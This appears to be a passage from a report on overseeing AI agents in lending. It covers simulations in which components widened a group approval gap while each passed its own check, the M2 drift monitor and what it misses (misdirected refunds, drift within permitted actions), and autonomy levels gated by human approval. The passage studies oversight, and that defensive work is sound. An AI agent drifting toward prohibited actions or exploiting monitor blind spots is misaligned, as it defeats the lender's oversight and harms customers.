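De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components for 400 steps and repeated the run 20 times. The components adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, equivalent to approving 60% of one group and 19% of the other, yet no component failed its own check. They then added a monitor that restricted a tenth of the components and applied a correction whenever the gap exceeded 0.05. This held the gap at 0.052.

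The monitor could read the exact gap without delay, which no lender could do. The components were simple formulas rather than language models. The researchers say the sizes of these effects will not carry over to real lending.

They also propose a measure called M₂, which compares the mix of actions agents take with the mix the firm expects. It is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose our payment agent's actions are normally 90% loans, 8% refunds and 2% commissions, and this week they are 80%, 18% and 2%. M₂ falls only to 0.98, although refunds have more than doubled. Over 1,000 payments, that fall is much too large to be chance, so the lender would need to set its trigger very close to 1. M₂ would not fall if the agent made the usual number of refunds but sent them to the wrong people.

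In a second simulation, M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the simulated behaviour to shift among permitted actions first and reach the prohibited one later. M₂ is best able to catch this pattern early, and real agents may not follow it.

M₂ is part of an architecture called ARIA, which also maps the data, models and tools that agents share. The map could show our lender that its payment agent and fraud filter use the same customer database, so one fault there could both cause a bad payment and disable the filter that should stop it. ARIA also has five levels of autonomy, from human review of every output to checks only after the fact. An agent can move up a level only with human approval, but a violation can move it down immediately.

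Our lender could start its payment agent at the lowest level, with a person approving every payment, and let it make routine payments alone after three months, or about 6,000 payments, without an error. That record would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.05%, or one wrong payment a month, so the spending limits should stay in place.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

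Automatic limits have some of the best practical support, since they stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order. Statistical theory and loan records support checking outcomes as well as inputs. Randomised experiments support asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see a score. The evidence for named owners with the power to stop a system is weaker, because it comes mostly from investigations of failures. The amber and red limits, the deadlines and the twice-yearly drills are sensible practice, but nobody has compared lenders that use them with similar lenders that don't.

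The newer designs have less evidence behind them. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* has five escalation states that would suit a lender, but it evaluated its method on facial recognition. Aldridge and Krawciw offer a 90-day plan that covers payments, and a drift alarm based on how closely an agent's decisions vary with their costs. They demonstrated the alarm only on synthetic data, though a firm could calculate a version of it from its own logs. *From Tasks to Teams* describes an auditing system that runs ten tests on a whole team of financial agents, including tests of how they work together. The paper tried the system with six AI models on three groups of tasks, which is closer to real use than a formula but still a benchmark.

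De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set out what would count against their own design. They propose comparing similar operations with and without limits on agents' authority, planting faults in both, and measuring how long violations last and how often the controls delay legitimate business. They acknowledge that a bank testing its own system has a reason to find that it works, so they want researchers to register their hypotheses in advance and outside academics to be free to publish the results.

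Our lender could run a small test of this kind without waiting for them, by feeding 20 faulty payment instructions a month into a copy of its system that can't move real money. If the controls stopped 57 of 60 faults in three months, the true catch rate would probably be between 86% and 99%. That might be good enough for small refunds, but the lender should still have a person approve payments to new accounts.
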